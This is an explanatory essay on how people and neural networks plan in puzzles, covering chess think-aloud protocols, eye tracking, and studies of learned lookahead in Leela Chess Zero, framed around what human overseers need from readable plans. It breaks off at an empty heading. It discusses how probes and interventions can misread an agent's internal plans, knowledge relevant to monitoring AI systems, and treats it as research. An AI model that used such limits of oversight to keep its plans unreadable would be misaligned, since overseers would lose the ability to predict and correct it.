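# How people and learned agents plan in puzzles, and what this means for oversight

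## What planning is, and how it can be observed in people and in networks

Planning is working out where actions would lead before taking them. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* defines it as evaluating possible future actions with a model of the environment. A "model" here is anything, in a head or a machine, that gives the result of an action without anyone carrying it out. Psychologists have long studied planning with puzzles and board games, which have few rules and make it clear whether a player has succeeded. Computer scientists train neural networks on the same puzzles. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program does well, and nobody writes the rules by which it chooses. A learned agent is a system that has learned how to choose actions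 through such training.

Planning is hidden in both people and networks. A person thinks silently before moving, and a network turns a position into a move through arithmetic that no one can follow by eye. This matters for oversight, which requires people to check what a system is doing or about to do and to be able to correct it in time. Following the plan lets them step in before the system acts, but if they misread it, they may step in at the wrong moment or not at all.

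### A puzzle with five states

A traveller stands at a harbour with one coin and wants to reach a lighthouse on an island. A kiosk sells a ferry ticket or a map, each for one coin, with no refunds. The ferry is the only way across, and a path leads from the landing stage to the lighthouse. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. This puzzle has five states: harbour with coin, harbour with ticket, harbour with map, landing stage, and lighthouse. The state with the map is a dead end because no move leads out of it.

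To solve the puzzle forward, the traveller first considers whether to spend the coin on the ticket or the map. The map leads nowhere, so the traveller goes back in thought and tries the ticket, which leads to the ferry and then to the lighthouse. The search tree is the branching set of states that can be reached from the present one, move by move. Lookahead is working out what follows from a move before making it, and planning depth is how many moves ahead a planner looks. At depth one, the two purchases look equally good, since either leaves the traveller at the harbour without a coin. Depth two shows that the map is a dead end, and depth three reaches the lighthouse. Some researchers measure depth by counting the longest line of moves a player says aloud, while others infer it from the moves the player makes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

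Backward reasoning starts from the goal and works out what must be true just before it, then just before that. To reach the lighthouse, the traveller must first be on the landing stage, and to get there must first hold a ticket, so this search never considers the map. Holding the ticket is a subgoal, an intermediate state that the traveller seeks because it makes the goal reachable. The traveller can also search from both ends. One step forward from the coin gives the ticket and the map, two steps back from the lighthouse give the landing stage and the ticket, and the two searches meet at the ticket. Working backward takes little search here because only one state leads into each state along the route. It is much less clear where to start in a game where an enormous number of final positions count as a win.

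A puzzle with five states needs no special search method, but larger puzzles quickly become impractical to search in full. If each state offers b moves and the solution takes d moves, a full search has to check b^d lines of play, so each extra move multiplies the work by b. With ten moves per state and a twelve-move solution, that is 10^12 lines, which would take a computer eleven and a half days at a million lines a second. A twenty-move solution would take about three million years. If each state also has ten predecessors, searching the twelve-move puzzle from both ends takes two trees of depth six, or about two million lines, which the computer can check in two seconds. A correct subgoal halfway along reduces the work by the same amount, while any effort put into a wrong one is wasted. Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) describe subgoals as one plausible way to deal with state spaces too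 large to search exhaustively, and add that how people find good ones is not well understood.

Any planner facing a hard puzzle must leave most of the decision tree unexamined. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues treat planning as a series of mental operations that build up this tree, with a penalty for each operation. In their model, the best strategy maximises the expected value of the resulting plan minus the total penalty, so a planner who stops early may still be planning well.

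### Listening to people and watching their eyes

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says when told to voice every thought while solving a problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on such records for their theory of problem solving, but many psychologists distrusted them as a form of introspection. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) responded with a theory of when speech reports thought. People can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. They can voice thoughts already in words directly, but they must first translate images into words, which takes time without changing the course of their thinking. Having to explain their reasons does change their thinking, because they must attend to something new.

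The same theory predicts what verbal reports will omit. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally can report the intermediate products, but someone adding 3 and 4 gets the answer without any intermediate steps to report. With practice, more of a skill runs without reportable steps, so an expert's protocol can contain little about the parts of a task the expert does most skilfully. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". They also rank evidence by how the experimenter obtained it. The traveller muttering "ferry, so I need a ticket" is good evidence of a subgoal. A "yes" to the question "did you use a subgoal?" is much weaker evidence, because a person could give that answer without remembering how they solved the problem.

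Thinking aloud can alter the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students work on four tasks, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud. Speaking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It did not reliably change accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for an effect on the addition, which loads short-term memory heavily, but predicts none on the gambles. Each of these figures comes from only six people, who did 45 problems each.

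The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), which covers 94 studies. Ericsson is also an author of the original theory. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that, as the theory predicts, performance did not change when people only voiced their current thoughts, but improved when they also had to give explanations. However, an average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. This happened in the study by Russo and colleagues, where speaking made no significant difference to accuracy across the four tasks combined. Double and Birney also cite an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a pattern test, while three other tasks showed no effect.

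Thinking aloud may change how people solve a puzzle, so it is sensible to include a comparison group that solves the same puzzle silently. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included one in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, which recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Silent players solved 53 per cent of the problems and speaking players 49 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Speaking players also took longer, about 125 seconds against 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking slowed the players without changing their method, but doesn't prove it, because the same problems may be hard with either of two methods.

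Eye tracking does not require people to speak. The eyes move in jumps and pause on one spot between them, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers take each pause, called a fixation, as a sign of what the person is processing. The shortest step that Ericsson and Simon expect to find in speech lasts a second or two, long enough for several fixations. If the harbour puzzle is shown as a diagram on a screen, a gaze that moves from lighthouse to landing stage to kiosk looks like backward reasoning.

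The traveller could instead have found the route already and be checking it, or could be taking in the picture. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) calls fixation measures proxies for attention and thought. It notes that researchers still dispute Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's eye-mind hypothesis, roughly the claim that people look at whatever they are thinking about. Even the number of fixations depends on the settings of the software that detects them. Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz showed this in the nineteenth century by fixing his gaze on a pinhole of light in a dark room and attending to a region away from it. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* points out that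 fixations also don't reveal when a person is reasoning from memory.

One remedy is to design a task in which gaze should closely track the planning operations, as Callaway, Yu and Mattar did in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*. But people may plan differently in such a task than they do on an ordinary board.

### Reading a network and altering it

A game-playing network commonly has two outputs. The policy is the weight it gives each available move, and the value is its estimate of how good the position is. In the harbour example, a good policy puts nearly all its weight on the ticket, and a good value estimate drops sharply once the traveller holds the map. Neither output includes the lighthouse or the ferry. A network could get both outputs right by planning or from a habit learned in training.

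Some systems add a search written by a programmer, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a search tree selectively. In each round, it follows moves through the existing tree, preferring those that have turned out well or that the policy favours, but giving some weight to moves it has hardly tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, gets an estimate of its value, and uses that estimate to update the running averages for the moves that led there. After many rounds it usually plays the move it has explored most. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, balances promising and neglected moves with an explicit formula. The tree is stored in the computer's memory, and an engineer can print it. A model-free agent, which learned by trial and error and has no built-in simulator or search, has no comparable tree to print. If it plans at all, the plan is somewhere in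 its internal activity, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a common measure of strength in games. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) per game against a player rated B, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. People and programs can be rated on the same scale if they play in the same pool or in linked pools. The rating measures only results, so it doesn't show how a player reached them.

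Researchers can look for a plan inside a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from the network's activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f for the network, which turns an input x into an output, and g for the probe, which maps the activity at layer l, f_l(x), to some property z. If z is "the agent will board the ferry two moves from now", a successful probe yields a decoded plan, the future actions that researchers read out of the network. A high score has to be compared with a baseline, because probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe may memorise its training examples. One check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on scrambled labels and subtract that score from the real one.

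A probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Setting the first unit to 100 leaves the output at 9. But a probe on that unit recovers i + j perfectly, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

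Setting the unit to 100 is an intervention, in which researchers change a network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on a network that counts shapes in an image. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape erased, then transplanted activity from one run into the other. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the places where the shapes lay with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting that activity changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same places, but transplanting the activity changed the network's answer from one to two. So neither a successful probe nor a failed one shows whether the network uses the activity.

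The results are less clear-cut in language models, where the use a model makes of the information a probe detects is evidently a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness and split the model's activity into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12 against 8.5 per cent.

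*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue records of Othello games. Researchers used probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or blank. When they edited that activity, the network's output changed to match the altered board. This shows that the network tracks the current position, but a plan concerns future positions, and detecting one takes a further experiment.

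An intervention may leave some of the target information in place or damage other information associated with it, which makes a change in behaviour hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) cites earlier work that found both problems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway, so its success is evidence of influence but is not enough to explain the behaviour.

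### What an overseer needs from a plan

An overseer needs a plan that people can read, with states and moves they recognise, at a pace they can follow. The plan must also let them predict what the agent will do. To measure how much an explanation helps with this, Barez and colleagues propose comparing how accurately people predict the system's behaviour on new cases with and without the explanation. Finally, the plan must determine what the agent does. Deleting it should disrupt the behaviour that depends on it, and rewriting it should make the agent act differently.

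A plan can be readable by a probe, predict what the agent does, or cause what it does, and it can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a probe reads "ticket, ferry, lighthouse" from an agent at the harbour, and the agent always goes on to do just that. The activity the probe reads might still have no effect on what the agent does, like the first unit in the adding network. An overseer could then use the probe for warning, but couldn't change the agent's behaviour by altering that activity. Or the plan might determine the first move and then be replaced by another, so that the overseer reads the plan correctly but predicts the later moves wrongly. A plan might also control everything the agent does in a form that no probe has yet detected.

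How often learned agents will meet these needs depends on how they plan, and there are two opposed expectations about this. The first is that they will plan much as people do, because the puzzle imposes its structure on any solver. Every solver faces the same dead ends and has too many move sequences (b^d) to search them all, and subgoals and backward reasoning save work for networks as well as for people. The second is that they may plan differently, because their limits are different. People can hold only a few items in mind and consider them more or less one at a time, and their strategies suit these limits. A network processes many numbers at once, and its training rewards winning whether or not a person would recognise the steps. If the best strategy depends on how much effort each mental operation takes, as it does in Callaway and van Opheusden's calculation, then a planner that finds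 different operations easy or hard may have no use for human strategies.

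## Chess players: what they say and where they look

Psychologists have been collecting think-aloud protocols from chess players since the 1930s. Later researchers keep returning to the collection in Adriaan de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), first published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and a tournament player. Between 1938 and 1943 he recorded six grandmasters, four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten club players, some of them while sailing to or from a tournament in Buenos Aires. Two of the grandmasters, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, had been world champions.

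Each player saw an unfamiliar position, usually from a real game, and had to choose a move as if in a tournament. They were to say every thought aloud, including the mistaken ones. De Groot had no tape recorder and took the words down by hand, so players had to name each move in full instead of muttering something like "he takes, I take", as they normally would. Most of them said this slowed their thinking. Euwe felt that his protocols gave a fair picture of how he thought in a game. Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent, so his protocols have gaps.

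To compare the protocols, de Groot gave a letter to each first move that players considered and wrote down the order in which each player took them up. One club player produced the string c-c-c-f-l-c-e-f-e-e and then played e. Each letter in the string marks a fresh start, a point where the player began examining a move anew, so this player made ten fresh starts on only four different moves. The 46 protocols de Groot coded this way average about nine fresh starts and between four and five different moves. The position he used most often had 56 legal moves. In 29 of the 46 protocols, the player left a move for another and later came back to it.

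### Coming back to the same move

A protocol from the Dutch master Nico Cortlever shows what these returns achieve. He had Black in an endgame against dangerous pawns, and he could try to block the pawns or attack the white king. One of his candidate moves brought a rook to a file where it attacked a pawn.

He mentioned this rook move in passing while still taking in the position. He soon dropped it, because White's rook could invade in reply, and said he should play a king move. Then he noticed that the invasion would let his own rook take the white pawn, so White would have to guard the pawn first. He looked at the rook move again as part of a plan to block the pawns, and disliked the result. After trying three other moves, he came back to it with the other plan, which was to push a pawn on the king's side, move the rook across and attack the king. This line ran to about nine half-moves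 (a half-move is one move by one player), while his earlier lines from the same move had stopped at five or fewer. "Maybe not so crazy," he said. He checked another white reply, dismissed two alternatives and played the rook move after 15 minutes of thought.

In what de Groot calls progressive deepening, a player first gets a general sense of the position, then tries out moves with one or two sample lines each, then investigates the promising ones more thoroughly, and finally tries to prove to himself that his choice is right. Early on, one bad line is enough to set a move aside, though the player may return to it. Later, he wants more evidence before rejecting a move. This is sensible if each mental operation takes effort, since a quick look at several moves shows which of them deserve a longer one.

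It also makes the protocol hard to use for prediction. Anyone who stopped listening when Cortlever said he should play the king move would have predicted the wrong move. De Groot saw this so often that he refused to count an announcement as a decision, and ended the session only when the player moved a piece. Even a complete protocol seldom contains a full argument for the move. According to de Groot, players nearly always stop calculating while some doubt remains, and can then choose a move on a hunch or because they like it.

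### Depth, patterns and skill

De Groot found that masters calculated hardly any further ahead than weaker players, contrary to what he had expected. He compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong club players, on the same position. The longest line each player spoke averaged 6.8 half-moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. (Studies of four-in-a-row instead infer depth from the moves played.) The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 different first moves and the experts 3.4. But four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

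A sample of ten people and one position cannot rule out a difference in depth, particularly as the experts' longest lines ranged from three half-moves to ten. The position also required little depth, since a few short lines were enough to justify the winning move, which gave up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. The weaker players had trouble thinking of such a move at all, and many never mentioned it in their protocols.

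De Groot concluded that strong players differ mainly in what they see before they start calculating. To test this, he showed four players 16 positions for 2 to 15 seconds each and asked them to reproduce the boards from memory. On the 14 positions he scored, Euwe got 93 per cent and de Groot himself, playing the part of a weak master, got 91. A former champion of Utrecht got 70, and a weaker club player just over 50. After five seconds with one position, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly and had also picked out the only winning move as worth considering. He placed one knight by reasoning that the king had no free square beside it, so something had to be standing there.

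Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master replaced about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master did no better than the others, so the master's advantage on real positions was not simply a better memory.

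Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master has learned many familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and stores each group in short-term memory as a single item. To find the chunks, they timed the pauses between placements as players rebuilt each board. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand side by side, or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related hardly more often than by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three kinds: chains of pawns, the usual shelter around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

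If everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, all three players should have recalled the same number of chunks, and only the size of the chunks should have differed. The master's first chunks were larger, at 3.8 pieces against 2.6 and 2.4, but he also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggest that he may have organised his chunks into larger structures, or filled in pieces from his general knowledge of such positions. Later researchers revised the theory to include larger patterns with slots for details that vary. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) cites indirect estimates of between 10,000 and 300,000 chunks for a grandmaster.

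The theory explains how a player can choose well without looking far ahead. A familiar pattern brings to mind the kinds of move that tend to work in such positions, and the player calculates only those. Similarly, the policy in a chess network favours a few moves before any search begins. Chase and Simon think that players recognise patterns too quickly to describe the process, and probably can't observe it through introspection. If they are right, a protocol records the player's search among four or five moves but not the recognition that excluded the other fifty.

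The claim that search matters little is less well supported. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had mostly compared grandmasters with players who were also far above average, which could hide a difference. Chassy and Gobet report that later studies with a wider range of players consistently found that stronger players searched more, although in some of them grandmasters and international masters searched much less than ordinary masters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, suspected that the difficulty of the positions explained this, so they gave players very complex ones. In these positions, stronger players looked deeper, searched faster and examined more positions. The strongest players' results on these measures were up to ten times those in earlier studies.

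Campitelli and Gobet conclude that experts adapt their method to the task, relying on patterns when a position is simple or time is short and searching extensively when the position requires it and they have time. De Groot's result fits this, since his grandmasters faced a position where a short search was enough. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated his study with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. How far ahead a player looks is therefore a poor guide to skill unless one also knows how much search the position required.

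Knowledge of patterns also matters, and it is surprisingly specific. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment with players who specialised in particular openings (the first phase of the game). These players did worse by one standard deviation of skill in positions from openings they did not play, a drop that would bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master.

### What a glance takes in

Eye tracking can record what players do in the first seconds of a decision, when they say least. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, measured how much of the board a player takes in around each fixation. Their display showed the position properly only within a window that followed the player's gaze. Players did a flicker task, in which two versions of a position alternate and the player looks for the difference. Someone who takes in more of the board at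 once can make use of a larger window. Experts had much larger spans than weaker players on real positions, but not on random ones, the same contrast that Chase and Simon had found in memory.

In another task, the players saw a three-by-three board with a king and one or more pieces that might be attacking it, and had to say whether the king was in check. Reingold and colleagues found that experts needed fewer fixations and placed a larger share of them between the pieces. They seemed able to take in the relation between two pieces without looking directly at either. *It Takes Two* reports a similar pattern when players had to identify a chess piece. Novices looked at the piece, while experts looked beside it or at the centre of the board. The two groups moved their eyes similarly when the shapes had nothing to do with chess.

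An expert chess player's gaze doesn't always show which piece he is thinking about, because he may look at an empty square from which he can see two or three pieces at once. Gaze is a better guide to what beginners are thinking, but an overseer has less reason to learn from their thinking.

Gaze is more informative about which region of the board a player favours. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes a study in which Charness and colleagues asked players to find White's best move. The experts had an average Elo rating of 2238 and the intermediate players 1786, a gap at which the stronger player can expect about 0.93 points per game. Experts spent a larger share of their fixations on pieces relevant to the best move, even within their first five fixations, which took little more than a second. A later analysis of the first ten seconds found that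 experts moved from short fixations to longer ones, which the researchers interpret as a change from taking in the position to working on the problem. The intermediate players were still making short fixations when the ten seconds ended.

### Looking for a better move

Speech and gaze can also contradict each other. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) found this in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. They asked players to find the shortest way to force checkmate in a position that contained two. One was a five-move smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king whose own pieces block its escape. Strong players know the standard sequence by heart. The other mate was less familiar but took only three moves.

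In an earlier experiment with this position, players thought aloud. They all quickly saw the smothered mate, then said they were looking for a shorter mate. Those who didn't find it were then given a nearly identical position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and they all found the three-move mate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet give the share of players at each level who found the shorter mate in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, including weaker players who saw only the second version.

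| Level | Standard deviations above the average player | Both mates possible | Only the short mate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

International masters did about as well on positions with the familiar mate as Class A players did on positions without it, and the two levels below international master show the same gap. The familiar idea lowered these players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.03 points per game.

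For the eye-tracking experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited two new groups of candidate masters. The first group saw the position with both mates, and none of them found the shorter one. The second saw the position with only the short mate, and all of them found it. Everyone in the first group said they had looked for something quicker after spotting the smothered mate, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces of that mate and spent little time on those the shorter mate required. The second group at first looked equally at squares that mattered to the solution and squares that did not, then shifted to the important ones shortly before announcing the answer.

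Bilalić and colleagues explain the effect as a loop. A player's first idea draws attention to the parts of the board relevant to it, and the player finds more there that fits the idea, which keeps attention there. The effect can continue after the familiar mate is removed. Players who had first struggled with the two-mate position then took 78 seconds to find the short mate, while players of similar strength who had not seen that position took 37.

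The first group's eye movements and their failure to find the mate both suggest that they searched less widely than they reported. People can attend to squares they are not looking at, so the eye movements alone don't rule out a wider search. But equally strong players found the mate without much difficulty, and they looked at the key squares before finding it.

There is no reason to think the players were lying. They meant to search for a shorter mate and believed they were doing so. But they were describing their own activity, and under Ericsson and Simon's theory such descriptions are less reliable than thoughts spoken aloud as they occur. A list of the moves they were actually trying might have revealed the fixation. People cannot fully observe their own planning, so even a sincere report can misdescribe it. An overseer who relied on what these players said would have concluded that they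 had searched the board properly and that no quicker mate existed.

Players do sometimes abandon a familiar move for a better one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of experts and novices on problems where the familiar move and the best move lay in different parts of the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices rejected it and looked away from it. Players were therefore most at risk of missing the best move when their first idea was good enough that they had no reason to doubt it.

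## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores what it finds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network gives the most weight to a few moves in each position, and a Monte Carlo tree search normally tries them out. Researchers who want to know whether the network has learned to look ahead by itself turn the search off and play the move with the most weight after a single pass over the position. A bot that uses only these move weights, called the policy, from a slightly smaller Leela network has passed a rating of 2600 in fast games on Lichess, which puts it below the best people but far above most amateurs.

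Such strength could come from many rules of thumb about the current position, or from lookahead inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) presented the first evidence of lookahead in Leela.

### How the network reads a board

Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it treats each square of the board as a language model treats a word. It holds a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. At the start, these numbers describe the piece on that square and the squares a piece could reach from there. The lists then pass through 15 layers, each of which revises them, whether the position is easy or hard. Each layer begins with 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares, and ends with a small feed-forward network, which reworks each square's list separately.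 A head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), and each weight sets how much information passes from one square to the other.

After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A separate output gives the value as the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Since the score of the immediate move depends on its two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares where those moves take place, so they looked for it there.

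### A knight sacrifice

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn has to take it. White's rook then goes to h4 and gives checkmate. Without that rook move, White has lost a knight for nothing. Jenner and colleagues count in half-moves, so the knight move is the first, the pawn's capture the second and the rook move the third.

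The researchers wanted puzzles that a network could hardly solve without lookahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and threw out any in which a tiny Leela network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply had to be easy even for the tiny network to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, as in the knight example. The figure for the original collection was 47 per cent.

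Their main method, activation patching, is the kind of transplant that Huang and Chang performed on their shape-counting network. It uses a corrupted copy of the position that differs in one detail, such as an extra pawn or a piece on another square. A program tries a few hundred such changes and keeps those that stop Leela from choosing the winning move but hardly affect the tiny network, because such a detail probably matters for what happens later in the line. The researchers run Leela on the original position and on the copy, recording the activations each time. Then they run the original again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. If the probability of the winning move falls sharply, the choice depended on something stored on that square at that layer. They repeat this for every square and every layer.

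In the knight puzzle, the corrupted copy differed from the original only on h6, so, as expected, patching h6 has the strongest effect in the early layers. In the late layers, patching g6 has the strongest effect, where the network is about to score the knight move. In the middle layers, the strongest effect comes from patching h4, the square the rook will reach two half-moves later.

The same sequence appears across the whole set. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so this drop would take a move from 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, the researchers took the strongest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. These effects averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50 per cent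 to 37.

For the third move to influence the first, information has to travel from one landing square to the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, a single head in layer 12 stood out. Its largest weight often runs from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, so in the knight puzzle it would carry information from h4 to g6. This weight is one of about 1.5 million in the network, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

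Other heads connect squares that lie a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Leela apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after landing there.

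Given the square where the network's chosen move lands, a probe trained on Leela's activations identified the landing square of the third move in 92 per cent of the puzzles. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights did so in 15 per cent. The patching results point to the same squares and show that the network uses the information stored there.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves and where lookahead should help, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. The effects are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight has less effect than zeroing the rest of the head. They followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also could not explain how the network works out that line.

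### Longer lines and rival moves

A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), examined the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. In most types of puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth half-move affected the network's choice. A probe predicted the seventh half-move better from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's lookahead at about this point.

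In their longest spoken lines, De Groot's grandmasters and experts also reached nearly seven half-moves. The match is probably a coincidence, because De Groot counted the moves that players said aloud in one position, while Cruz measured how far ahead traces of the right continuation can be detected in forced sequences.

The network handles a line differently depending heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues found is important when the opponent captures on the square where the player's first move landed and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves land on the same square, two other heads matter more. When all three land on different squares, no single head has much effect. The original head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and a neighbouring head matters more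 in other lines. An overseer who had learned to read lookahead from one head would therefore miss it in many positions.

Cruz's probes could also read the opponent's moves from the network's activity, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. A human player's calculation often depends on the opponent's reply, as when Cortlever dropped his rook move because White's rook could invade. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not lower the network's evaluation of the first move.

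To find out whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves about equal probability. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely, as it would in any network that weighs moves against each other. But patching the landing square of the third move in one line also often made the first move of the other line more likely. So the network's choice between the two first moves depended partly on what would come after each. Cruz still does not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, since a network might have learned what such sequences look like without working through them.

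Leela seems to process two such lines side by side, whereas a person would examine them in turn. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the activity of a newer Leela network into many features and listed the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two lists shared only 7 per cent of their features on average, and less than 2 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the rival move. Some of this separation comes from the design, since the network scores each move using the squares where it starts and ends.

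### Reading a move from every layer

Most studies of learned planning, including those that decode plans from a Sokoban network, focus on cases where the planning works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for cases where it fails, using the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To see which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, they zeroed the contributions of all later layers and fed the result to the policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a full set of move weights at every layer.

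The early layers' choices are weak but not random. When the researchers had the layers play one another, the first layer's policy reached an Elo rating of 609 and the sixth layer's reached 993. The rating rose slowly to 1117 by the twelfth layer, then sharply to 2268 over the last three. In most positions, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until those last layers.

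In one of the traced puzzles, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 to give mate with a rook. The input favours queen moves, and the earliest layers favour captures. The knight sacrifice takes the lead about halfway through, but is then overtaken by a queen check that just loses the queen. The sacrifice regains the lead, loses it to a quiet rook move, then finishes first with 88 per cent of the weight.

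In de Groot's letters, this would look much like a player's protocol, with the right move coming up, dropping out and returning. But each time Cortlever returned to his rook move, he had a new plan and calculated further, a pattern de Groot described as progressive deepening. Every layer of the network works on all the squares at once, rather than dropping one move to examine another, and the list of favourites is what the output *would* be if the later layers did nothing. The queen check led for a time, but that doesn't mean the network tried it and refuted it. Nor does the network stop and play a forced mate once it has found one, because the remaining layers always run.

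### Solutions that disappear

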